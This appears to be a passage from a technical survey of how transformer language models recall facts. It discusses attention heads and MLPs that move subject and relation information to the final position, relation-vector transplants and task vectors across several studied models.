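A head's output is linear in the vector it reads once its attention score is fixed. Leaving out layer normalization, heads with attention scores $\alpha_h$ on the subject together write

$$\sum_h \alpha_h\, s\, W_{OV}^{h} = s \Big(\sum_h \alpha_h W_{OV}^{h}\Big)$$

which is a single matrix applied to $s$. If extraction consisted only of heads reading the subject vector, with scores that depend on the relation and hardly on the subject, a linear map would describe it well. The failures must come from whatever breaks this pattern, such as attention scores that vary with the subject, or MLPs that process the information before or after it moves.

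This also limits what we can infer from the linear map about where a fact is stored. The Jacobian of a head with fixed attention is its entire OV matrix, including every association stored there. A map built from eight subjects can therefore give the right answer for a ninth because the head already stores that subject-attribute pair, rather than because the attribute was present in the subject's vector.

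Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the vector in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo 3 7B, a linear map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. To test whether they could predict this gap without knowing the relation, they averaged Jacobians over prompts of the form "Russia is known for" for each type of subject. They then applied the average to a subject's vector and recorded how highly the result ranked the correct answer for the relation being tested. Across 28 relations, these ranks correlated with the success of the linear maps at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The attributes rate had a correlation of about zero or below in all seven models, which is a further reason to doubt that it measures what heads can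 extract.

So relations seem to be easy to read linearly when the subject is already strongly associated with the answer. The exceptions are relations with very few or very many possible answers. Maps from a name to a gender succeed because there are only two answers, and maps to a parent fail because nearly every person has a different one. Scoring only the first token also inflates the results for some relations. For "attended university", the model's answer was just "University" for 54 of 91 people.

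Rohweder and colleagues also split each map into a constant part and a part that depends on the subject. They tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and it got 12 right. It still got 12 right when they replaced its subject part with the one from the largest-city map, but none when they used the constant part alone. The constant part seems to specify the relation, and the subject part to provide information about the country that more than one relation can use.

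### How the roles form during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed attention heads and MLPs through the training of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. They compared 40 snapshots with the finished model on 160 facts from ten relations. For each token, they traced the prediction back through the network and kept the heads and MLPs that contributed more than a threshold. They gave each one the broadest role it qualified for: general (active across all kinds of tokens), entity (active for names), relation-answer (active for the answers of one relation) or answer-specific (active for the answer to a single fact).

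The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. General heads rose from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. General heads almost always kept their role from one snapshot to the next, but answer-specific heads kept it only 48% of the time. Many became inactive, and other heads took their place.

Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as the model reassigning heads as it learns, but part of the turnover may come from how the head roles are defined. With 12 to 20 facts per relation, a head that helps with two or three answers already counts as a relation-answer head, so a small change can move it to another role. They also note that the answer-specific heads in the last snapshot overlap by only 0.2 with those in the final model. But the model had trained on 838 billion tokens at that snapshot and 2.7 trillion by the end, so more than two-thirds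 of training happened in between.

The MLPs looked more stable than the heads. All 32 stayed active, most of them in general roles, though many shifted to relation-answer roles around the time accuracy passed 80%. This is weak evidence that MLPs are more stable, because the analysis counted each MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, as one unit and used a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs but 0.1 for heads.

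The model reached 80% accuracy after 104 billion training tokens on a group of relations mostly about places, such as a country's capital, but needed 293 billion for relations whose answer is a person, such as a film's director or a company's chief executive. The researchers suggest that the training data contains many more prominent people than places, which makes the right name harder to single out. The number of possible answers may also be why linear maps fail on the relation between a company and its chief executive.

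## How the relation steers the answer

The vector at "Music" cannot depend on the words that follow it, so "is owned by" must affect the answer elsewhere in the network. There are two main interpretations of how it does this.

In the three-step account's query reading, the final position already contains information about the relation when attention heads start to read from the subject. This lets the relation control which heads attend to "Music", and so which attribute reaches "by".

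In the additive reading, the subject and the relation each support a set of candidate answers independently. Some parts of the network raise the scores of words associated with Beats Music, such as "Apple", "headphones" and "streaming". Others raise the scores of possible owners, such as "Apple", "Sony" and "Google". The model answers "Apple" because it is the only candidate whose score is raised by both.

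The two readings differ on what happens when the question changes. If the question is when Beats Music launched, the query reading predicts that the heads that write "Apple" will mostly stop attending to "Music". Under the additive reading, those heads may keep writing "Apple", but a year then scores higher because nothing else raises the score for "Apple".

### Splitting a head's output by source token

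Comparing the readings requires knowing how much of the support for "Apple" comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. Direct logit attribution provides part of this information. A token's logit, or raw output score, is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. Multiplying one component's output at the final position by the output weights for "Apple" therefore gives the amount that component adds directly to the "Apple" logit.

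Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, took the method a step further and split each head's contribution to the logit of a token $t$ by the position that the head reads:

$$\text{DLA}_h(j, t) = A_{Nj}\; x_j\, W_{OV}\, u_t$$

Here $N$ is the final position, and the other symbols are the attention score, source vector, OV matrix and output weights, as before. Suppose a head gives "Music" an attention score of 0.6, and the transformed "Music" vector would add 2.0 to the logit of "Apple" with a score of 1. The head then adds 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 to the logit from the subject. If it also gives "owned" a score of 0.3, and the transformed "owned" vector would add 1.0 with a score of 1, the head adds another 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 from the relation.

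The method counts only direct contributions, so a head gets no credit if a later MLP turns its output into "Apple". It also credits the position that the head reads, although the vector at "owned" may already contain information about Beats Music.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues applied this method mainly to Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". For each prompt they built two sets of words, using GPT-4 to generate candidates and then filtering them by hand. The set S contains attributes of the subject, which for Bryant include "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA". The set R contains possible answers to the relation, here "tennis", "golf" and "football". The right answer, "basketball", belongs to both.

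They then sorted the heads for each relation by how much the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens each contribute to the right answer through the head, averaged over that relation's prompts. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, and in a relation head the reverse is true. All other heads are mixed. Among the ten strongest heads for each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

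We can't tell from these labels which reading is right, because a head that takes its content from the subject could still depend on the relation for its attention score. If subject heads depended on the relation in this way, they would be less active when the prompt asks about something else, but they often stay active. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". Head 17 in layer 22 attends strongly to Jordan's name whatever the relation, and "basketball" is the only sport it extracts.

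Some subject heads do behave as the query reading predicts. For example, head 2 in layer 17, which extracts countries and related words, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries.

Relation heads produce much the same output for every subject. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest one ranks "city", "cities" and "metropolitan" near the top, with "London" eighth and "Paris" somewhat lower. The strongest relation head for sports raises "soccer" and "tennis" but also "violin", perhaps because people play all three. To check that these heads don't depend on the subject indirectly, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. This did not reduce performance on average for sports, but it slightly reduced the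 right answer's lead for countries.

Mixed heads extract information from both the relation and the subject. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 extracts information from the relation that favours "games" (1.08) over "basketball" (1.03). Information from the subject adds 0.40 to "basketball", raising the head's total for that word to 1.43, compared with 1.35 for "games".

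The MLPs at the final position also raise many members of R together. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", their combined output favours "Niger", "Georgia" and "Haiti", but does not particularly favour "France". For some relations, the MLPs' output depends on the subject in ways that affect the answer, and the paper does not explain these cases.

The model's final ranking reflects support from both the relation and the subject. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model ranks "France" first, followed by "Belgium", which fits only the relation, and "Paris", which fits only the subject.

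### How a sum can pick the answer

The following logits are invented to show how this works for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of":

| Contribution | France | Paris | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| MLPs at the final position | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The subject heads score "Paris" highest, while the relation heads and the MLPs score "Spain" highest. "France" ranks first only in the sum of their contributions. If these were the only three candidates, the softmax would give "France" about 70% of the probability, compared with 38% from the subject heads alone.

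Now suppose the relation in the prompt is the city instead. The subject heads write the same output as before, but the relation heads and MLPs now support cities. Swapping the values for "Paris" and "France" in those two rows gives "Paris" 4.9 and "France" 2.3, so the change of relation alone has changed the answer.

For recall to count as additive, Chughtai and colleagues require that several components each support the right answer, that they differ in which other words they support, and that together they favour the right answer even where some of them alone would not. Without these conditions the claim would be trivial, because every transformer adds up the outputs of its components.

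They measured how much each group matters by cutting its direct path to the output, which prevents later layers from compensating. The table shows how much the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose for four of the relations:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
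| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Removing relation heads has a large effect, as the additive reading predicts. These heads barely distinguish France from other countries, but without them "France" has a smaller lead over words like "Paris" that also fit the subject. The balance between groups varies a lot by relation, and some groups matter little for some relations.

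### Limits of the Pythia study

The 106 prompts cover only about 6 to 15 subjects per relation. Chughtai and colleagues chose facts with clear-cut answers, such as sports, countries and cities, and left out those where the answer repeats part of the subject's name. They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, though it usually came first. The ratio of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they describe the boundary of the mixed group as fuzzy.

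The researchers also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, but the relation heads in the larger Pythia model showed signs of a change. One of them, head 6 in layer 26, wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head wrote the same set of sports for every player. The relation tokens had apparently picked up facts about the player, so in such a model the relation's support for an answer is no longer independent of the subject.

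The facts also include few instances of the hardest case for the additive reading, a subject with two attributes of the same type. A person's city of birth and city of death, for example, are both cities associated with the person. Components that raise the scores of all cities would support both equally, so something has to connect the particular relation with the particular subject. In one prompt close to this case, about the university where Alan Turing was a professor, the model ranked "Manchester" first and "Cambridge", where Turing had studied, second. The study does not show how the model separated the two.

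### Choosing between answers from different years

Facts that change over time are a good test of this problem. Cristiano Ronaldo has played for both Real Madrid and Juventus, so boosting football clubs in general cannot decide between them. Niwa and colleagues studied how a year in the prompt determines the answer, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They took facts whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020 and kept those where the model gave correct, different answers for at least two years. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B.

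In attention knockout experiments, blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. Blocking the final position from attending to it in the middle and later layers also lowered that probability. Blocking the relation's tokens had little effect. Information about the year therefore reaches the final position both through the subject's tokens and directly.

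The vector at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" favours the club for the year in the prompt. Most of this effect does not come from a general signal for "2010" that is the same for every subject. When the researchers took the vector from a prompt with the right year, inserted it into a prompt about another year, and blocked all other access to the year, it recovered 24% to 38% of the difference in scores between the two years' answers. Adding the average difference between the two years' vectors, estimated from other subjects, recovered at most 10%.

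The relation then affects which heads read this vector. The researchers replaced one relation with another of the same length, such as "played for" with "was attending", and measured how each layer's attention to the last subject token was divided among its heads. In every layer of all four models, this division changed far more than when they replaced only the year.

This supports the query interpretation, but the year is a weak comparison because replacing the relation changes the words at the final position, from which the heads compute their scores. Better evidence comes from removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject, which changed more than half of the answers. Doing the same to heads selected for their sensitivity to the year changed only 2% to 5%.

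Niwa and colleagues took the difference between what attention brings to the final position in a run with one year and in a run with another, and added it to the run with the wrong year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the gap between the two years' answers. When they froze the MLPs at the final position so they could not respond to the change, the same addition recovered 1% or less. The MLPs in the upper layers therefore turn the year into a preference for one answer.

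These MLPs do more than those in Pythia 2.8B, which mostly seemed to raise all the possible answers together. Because "2010" alone does not point to Real Madrid, the MLPs must combine the year with something about Ronaldo that has already reached the final position, rather than add separate support for each.

### Adding the two routes

To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues blocked every later position from reading the year in all layers, then reopened one route or both. They measured how much this increased the right answer's lead over the answer for another year, compared with a run where no later position could read the year.

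In Llama, Qwen and Ministral, the gains from each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from both together. In the DeepSeek model the sum fell 7% short, a statistically significant difference. Both routes together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other positions reading the year. Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the direct route, so neither seems to back up the other.

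Where at least one route helped, both did in 73% to 82% of cases. This counts even tiny gains, and under stricter thresholds the figure is 42% to 66%. The balance depends on the relation:

| Relation | Share of the effect that comes through the subject |
|---|---|
| position held | 64% to 75% |
| member of sports team | 20% to 46% |
| owned by (fewer facts, three models) | 14% to 34% |

Facts that relied more on one route in one model also tended to do so in the others (rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models). This suggests that the balance depends on the facts themselves, or on how training text presents them, rather than on chance differences between models.

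"Additive" has a narrower meaning here than in the Pythia study. Niwa and colleagues show that two routes for the year separately affect the final scores. They do not show that the subject and the relation contribute separately, and their head experiments suggest that the relation changes how the model reads the subject.

The route through the subject exists only because the year comes first in these prompts. The prompts are all in English and come from one dataset.

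### Moving a relation to another subject

If the final position holds a representation of the relation, it should be possible to move it into a prompt about a different subject. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried this on Mistral 7B with prompts such as "Given France, the capital of this one is". They copied the vectors at the final position, from the first layer up to a chosen end layer, into a prompt with a different subject and a different question.

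When the end layer was between 9 and 17, the model answered the transplanted question about the subject of its own prompt 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the relation, and gave the original prompt's answer 3% to 9% of the time. When the end layer was between 18 and 32, it gave the original prompt's answer 87% to 98% of the time, because the copied vectors already contained information about the original subject.

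The relation vector also worked when the receiving prompt contained no question. Inserting it into a prompt such as "Given Germany," gave accuracy close to that of the full prompt for most relations. Accuracy dropped for a few, including a company's chief executive, for which linear maps also fail.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the same idea on four newer models: Llama 3 (3B and 8B), Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-2. Each test copied the final-position vector at a single layer from one prompt to another, for example from a prompt about the language of Japan to one about the capital of France. At each model's best layer, 79% to 86% of these transplants gave the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% gave the equivalent of "Japanese". The figures include grammatical tasks such as plurals as well as facts.

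The answer "French" is also good evidence that the subject's vector can be used to answer more than one question. The vector at "France" came from a prompt that asked for the capital, but the later layers could still get the language from it.

However, transplants do not show how the copied vector changes the answer. It could work as a query that makes different heads read from "France", or it could raise the scores of all languages, with "French" ending up highest because other heads supply everything related to France. Both mechanisms would produce the same answer.

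Wang and colleagues also found that the separation between relation and subject was less clear when the prompt gave the relation first. For past tenses and comparatives, information about the subject word affected the final position from the first layer, before the relation did. Agarwal used a different method and found that the relation took effect first in grammatical tasks too, so this exception may depend on the method.

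### What relation probes add

Popovič and Färber used probes to study what reaches the final position. The probes identified the relation with about 90% accuracy. This fell to about 65% when the probes could use only what each head read from the last subject token, and to about 60% when those parts were summed across heads.

Random guessing among five relations would be right 20% of the time, so the subject's share contains information about the relation. This could mean that the relation changes how strongly each head reads the subject, as in the query reading. But a probe can also predict the relation from the type of subject, since only stars and similar objects belong to a constellation. In these experiments, the subject's vector could also depend on the relation, because the model received the whole sentence, with blanks for the two entities, before completing it.

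Most of the signal came from elsewhere in the prompt. In examples the researchers inspected, the tokens that most influenced a correct choice often expressed the relation, such as "crosses" in a sentence about a bridge. This is consistent with relation heads reading the relation's tokens directly.

The probes did much worse on a harder test with 16 relations, where the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 67% to 72%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99% for "constellation" but 40% for "part of". Relations with many possible answers were harder to identify. The probes also don't show that the model uses this information about the relation to choose an answer.

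### How far the query reading survives

In Pythia 2.8B, heads write "basketball" even when the question asks for a country, and a large part of the right answer's score comes from components that raise the scores of all answers of the right type. These findings rule out a strict version of the query reading, in which the relation makes the heads extract only the attribute asked for.

A weaker version of the claim holds in the 7 to 8 billion parameter models, where the relation changes which heads read from the subject and the answer often depends on those heads. Some interaction between the relation and the subject seems necessary when the subject has several attributes of the same type. It need not happen in the attention scores, because the MLPs at the final position can also combine the two. For questions such as a country's capital, where the subject and the type of answer nearly determine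 the answer, separate support from the subject and the relation may be enough.

It is unclear whether the studies differ because of larger models, different facts or different methods. Chughtai and colleagues looked mostly at direct contributions to the output, while Niwa and colleagues removed information from heads and let the effects pass through later layers. Running both analyses on the same model and facts would help separate these explanations.

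A circuit that runs from subject to attribute works only in that direction, so training on "Beats Music is owned by Apple" may not help a model name a music service that Apple owns. Chughtai and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. Training the model to predict the subject from the attribute as well can reduce the failure, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained this way still seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

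## Relation vectors written by MLPs at the final position

In Pythia 2.8B, the MLPs at the final position mostly raise the scores of all the possible answers together. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that for some relations, the MLPs near the top add nearly the same vector whatever the subject is, and this can be enough to turn the subject into its attribute.

### From Poland to Warsaw

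The prompt gives one country's capital as an example and then asks for the capital of Poland. Under the vocabulary projection, the top token of the vector at the final position is "Poland" until the MLP in layer 19 adds its output, which changes the top token to "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues interpret this as the model applying the function "capital of" to the argument Poland. They compare it to word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector. In word2vec, the difference between a country's vector and its capital's is roughly the same for every country, so the vector for Warsaw lies close to Poland + (Paris − France).

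The change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in the projection could be misleading, however. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar sequence that was misleading in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. For prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the final position decodes as "Texas" at layer 25 and then as "Austin". Replacing the state or country at the city's own token could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the final position. These are two-step questions in a different model, so the result does not carry over directly to GPT-2 Medium, but it does mean that the sequence from "Poland" to "Warsaw" needs support from an intervention.

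### Moving the vector to another prompt

If layer 19 adds a general "capital of" vector, that vector should also work for other countries. Merullo and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They ran the prompt about Poland and saved the MLP outputs at the final position in layers 18 to 23.
2. They built a second prompt from repeated random words, arranged so that the final position represented China. Nothing in it mentioned capitals.
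3. They ran the second prompt with the saved outputs in place of the model's own, and checked whether "Beijing" rose in the ranking.

They did the same for two other tasks, uppercasing a word and putting a verb into the past tense. The transplanted outputs made the target the top token in 21.3% of cases for capital cities, 53.5% for uppercasing and 7.8% for the past tense. Capital cities rose from about rank 10 to rank 3.

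This is good evidence that part of what these MLPs write does not depend on the country, since a vector specific to Poland would not be expected to promote Beijing. But the transplant produced the right capital only about one time in five, and it had no real effect on 37% of the countries for which it should have worked. It hardly worked at all for the past tense. In GPT-J, the effects were weaker on two of the three tasks.

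The test also moves the outputs of six layers together, so it does not show that a single vector from layer 19 produces the effect. It supports the claim that the upper MLPs jointly write something reusable.

### Recalling an answer or copying it

Merullo and colleagues argue that the model needs this mechanism much more to recall answers than to copy them from the prompt. They tested this by removing 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 73 points when the model had to recall the answer and by 17 points when the answer was in the prompt.

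These figures come from a task about the colours of objects listed in the prompt. In one version, the model can repeat the colour word as written. In the other, it has to change the word's letter case, so the exact token it needs isn't in the prompt. BLOOM therefore has to recall another written form of a word rather than a fact such as who owns Beats Music. The result shows that the MLPs matter much more for producing a new token than for repeating one from the prompt, but it is only indirect evidence about factual recall.

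### What one fixed vector can do

Suppose that $x$ is the vector at the final position, $o$ is the vector that the MLP adds, and $u_t$ holds the output weights for token $t$. Ignoring normalization and any later layers, the new score for $t$ is

$$(x + o)\cdot u_t = x \cdot u_t + o \cdot u_t$$

The last term does not contain $x$. If $o$ is the same for every subject, it gives each token in the vocabulary the same bonus whether the subject is Poland or China. Comparing two candidate answers makes the consequence clear:

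$$\text{lead of Warsaw over Beijing} = x\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}}) + o\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}})$$

Only $x$ can differ between Poland and China, so the information that makes Warsaw right for one and Beijing right for the other must already be in $x$ before the MLP acts. The vector $o$ can shift the model's prediction from countries to capitals, but it cannot determine which capital belongs to which country.

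The following logits are invented to show this. The bonus is 5 for each capital and 0 for each country.

| Token | Poland, before | Poland, after | China, before | China, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Warsaw | 6 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Beijing | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Warsaw leads Beijing by 5 in the Poland columns both before and after the update. What changes is that Warsaw now also beats "Poland".

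The example also suggests two ways a transplant can fail. With a bonus of 2 instead of 5, Beijing would rise to 8 but stay behind "China" at 9. If the vector from the Poland prompt also favored Warsaw specifically, say by adding 11 to Warsaw and 5 to Beijing, the China prompt would produce "Warsaw" (12 against 11). Either failure could explain some of the cases in which Beijing did not come first, but the published rates do not distinguish between them.

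The measured ranks fit the derivation. Before the transplant, the correct capital was already at about rank 10 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, although the prompt had nothing to do with capitals. The MLP outputs increased the effect of this existing preference for Beijing on the prediction. The preference may exist because earlier layers retrieved the capital, or simply because the output weights for "China" and "Beijing" are similar, since the two words occur in similar texts.

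Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, build the same condition into a theoretical model. Each task has a vector $a$, and each question word shares with its answer a second vector $b$, at right angles to $a$. The question word is $0.1a + b$ and the answer is $a + b$, so adding $a$ to the question word gives $1.1a + b$, which is nearly the answer. This works because the question word and its answer, such as Poland and Warsaw, already share $b$. Bu and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to do this by gradient descent from question-and-answer sentences, but not from lists of word pairs alone. They also plot countries, capitals and the task vector at layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium and find roughly this arrangement. They limit their claims to one-token answers.

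The derivation's main omission is the later layers, which can respond to $o$ in ways that depend on the subject. The more of these layers there are, the less accurately the fixed bonus describes the effect of $o$. Some additions do keep their effect through many layers. In Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues added the output weights of a chosen capital to the vector at the final position, and from layer 7 onward this made that capital the top prediction at least 90% of the time. But the added vector was as long as the original one, which is much larger than what an MLP would normally add.

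### Which relations fit

Merullo and colleagues looked for the switch from subject to answer in more relations. They found it in one-to-one relations, such as country to capital, but not in many-to-one or many-to-many relations. Most noun plurals did not show it either, even though they are one-to-one. The relation in "Beats Music is owned by" is many-to-one, because Apple owns many things, so it is not among the relations with evidence for the mechanism.

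A fixed vector $o$ could also handle many-to-one relations, so the finding that GPT-2 Medium does not seem to use one there is not a mathematical necessity. France + $o$ and Germany + $o$ could both equal Europe exactly only if France and Germany had the same vector, but the model only has to rank "Europe" first. Adding a vector that raises the scores of all continents would do that, as long as the vectors for France and Germany both favour Europe over the other continents.

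In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) approximated the path from the subject's vector in an early or middle layer to the final output in GPT-J and Llama 7B, using the kind of linear map that Hernandez and colleagues introduced. Adding a constant vector to the matrix helped with the many-to-one relation between things and their colours. The matrix alone reproduced 19% of the model's answers, the vector alone reproduced 45%, and both together reproduced 70%.

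The pattern was reversed for changes in word form, such as plurals. Across 14 such relations in GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model 90% of the time, and adding the constant raised this only to 95%. Purely additive versions, including one modelled on the work of Merullo and colleagues, could not reproduce these relations. This may partly explain why the past-tense transplant did so badly. But the two experiments cover different parts of the network, and a relation that needs a matrix over the whole path might still end with a fixed vector added in the last few layers.

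An update that adds the same amount to each token's score in every prompt cannot map words to their opposites in both directions. Suppose that before the update, the model favours "possible" over "impossible" by 3 points in a prompt about "possible", and "impossible" over "possible" by the same margin in a prompt about "impossible". The update would have to raise "impossible" by more than 3 points relative to "possible" in the first prompt and do the reverse in the second, which no single vector can do. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives the word2vec form of this argument, in which "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal its own negative.

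Their main experiment tested this arithmetic in a modern model, Llama 2 7B, using its vectors for countries and capitals. They checked, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China has Beijing as its nearest neighbour. The raw vectors gave the right answer 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they multiplied the vectors by the summed OV matrices of 80 "concept induction heads", which copy a word's meaning from earlier in the text. They searched for the nearest neighbour only among the words in the task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. Keeping only 256 of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions did not hurt the results.

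Llama 2 7B has a constant vector offset from country to capital, but other information in the vectors partly hides it. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that the MLP vectors in GPT-2 Medium are these same offsets and that the upper MLPs have learned to operate on the concept heads' output.

### Fixed vectors in newer models

Most later tests use a related vector, usually called a task vector or function vector. Researchers give a model several worked examples of a task, take a vector from the residual stream at the final position, and insert it into a prompt without examples. Unlike the vector of Merullo and colleagues, it contains everything that attention and MLPs have written up to that layer, and it is usually inserted at a much earlier layer.

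Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each task, Nadaf took the average vector over 15 prompts with examples, subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them, and added the difference at the final position of new prompts. In the base Llama model, accuracy on capitals was 88% when the difference was added at layer 4 of 32, and 67% averaged over eight wordings of the prompt. Accuracy on the past tense ranged from 82% to 98% across the six models. These are upper estimates because they are the best results over many layers and steering strengths, but they are far above the transplant figures from GPT-2 Medium.

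These results do not show that a fixed vocabulary bonus works better in larger models. When Nadaf projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, the top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks with more than 90% accuracy. Between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input in the task. A vector that worked by raising the scores of all capitals would have capitals near the top of its projection. The vector enters at layer 4, so it more likely changes what the following layers do, for example which information the attention heads move to the final position or which MLP neurons become active.

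The results for opposites support the same conclusion. The vector reached 74% on them in the base Llama model, with an average best layer of 11. A fixed bonus at the output could not solve this task, so the layers between the addition and the output must have turned the same vector into different changes for different words.

Nadaf also reports that adding the vector makes the answer readable in Mistral but leaves almost no readable trace of it in Llama and Gemma on several tasks. For matching objects to colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of prompts with the answer among the top ten tokens rose from 1% to 92%. Scoring may explain part of the contrast. Nadaf counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the projection measure counts only the answer's first token. For capitals in the base Llama model, the readable share stayed below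 8% at every layer, including the upper ones, where the projection comes close to the model's actual prediction. The two measures would disagree in this way if the model put another word before the capital.

Extracted vectors do much worse in smaller models. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single worked example, formed as a weighted mixture of the original ones. One example can specify only a rank-one map, which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Such a map cannot represent some one-to-one mappings between many words, and Dong and colleagues confirmed that task vectors fail on these mappings in real language models.

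This does not contradict Merullo and colleagues, who found their mechanism specifically in one-to-one relations, because the two vectors have different functions. The task vector has to specify what the network computes, while the MLP output in GPT-2 Medium is added when the vector at the final position already ranks the right capital near the top.

*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) measured how much of the failure comes from how researchers obtain the vector. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, extracted vectors scored at most 10% on eight changes of word form and on opposites. Jhingran then trained one fixed vector per task for GPT-2 Large and added it halfway through the network. This raised accuracy to 65% on the past tense and 42% on opposites, compared with 82% and 70% for ten worked examples in the prompt. So a fixed vector can work fairly well even in a model of this family,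 and an extracted vector's low score may reflect poor extraction.

### Updates that depend on the subject

An MLP's output depends on its input, so it doesn't have to write a fixed vector. Jhingran compared the trained fixed vectors with a small added network that computes its update from the vector at the final position and a summary of the worked examples. This update did better than the fixed vector on seven of the nine tasks, and on the past tense it matched the ten examples, at 82%. It did worse on opposites (30%) and slightly worse on plurals.

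Some facts require this kind of dependence. For example, one person might have been born in Paris and died in Rome, and another the reverse. Suppose each person's vector is the same for both questions, and the model adds one fixed vector for "born in" and another for "died in". The "born in" vector must then favour Paris over Rome more than the "died in" vector does to get the first person right, but less to get the second person right. No pair of fixed vectors can meet both conditions, whatever information the subjects' vectors contain.

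An MLP can solve this problem without storing any facts. In one version of the idealized network in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, an MLP, instead of the attention heads, selects the answer from the subject's vector. It uses the relation to let one attribute through and suppress the others. This works even when all relations share the same set of possible answers, as with cities of birth and death. To check that the MLP contained no facts, the researchers froze it after training and gave the subjects new vectors encoding new random facts. The frozen MLP answered questions about these facts without further training.

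Such an MLP works for subjects it has never processed, so it is as general as the one Merullo and colleagues describe, but its output differs from subject to subject. Transplanting that output from Poland to China would therefore fail even though the MLP applies a general rule. This may explain some of the 37% of countries on which the GPT-2 Medium transplant had no real effect, so a failed transplant does not show that the MLPs stored each country's capital separately.

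## Lookup before or after the subject is copied

The three-step account and the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium both need attention heads that read the last subject position and write to the final one. In the three-step account, the lookup happens at the subject, so the vector at "Music" already contains "Apple" when the heads read it. In GPT-2 Medium, the heads copy "Poland" to the final position, and an MLP there looks up "Warsaw".

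### When a model might copy the subject first

Merullo and colleagues suggest how the two mechanisms might fit together. They speculate that models naturally learn to copy during training. When the next word is a changed form of a word in the prompt, as with "brown" and "Brown", attention heads copy the original word to the final position and later layers transform it. If the early layers have enriched a subject, the same heads would copy its attributes. If the early layers cannot enrich it, the heads would copy only the name, and the model would have to apply the relation afterwards. Merullo and colleagues do not test this idea and write that it is unclear how and when the two mechanisms interact.

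If they are right, a model should copy the subject first for relations whose answers are missing from the subject vector. Rohweder and colleagues measured something close to this in OLMo 3 7B. They read each subject vector without specifying a relation, relying only on prompts such as "Russia is known for". The top five tokens of this reading included the country for 71% of cities, the capital for 42% of countries, the sport for 36% of athletes, the headquarters for 2% of companies and the father for 1% of people. As a check, they let the model write freely about each subject. Relations whose answers came up more often in that text also tended to score higher in the reading (a rank correlation of 0.57 over 14 relations).

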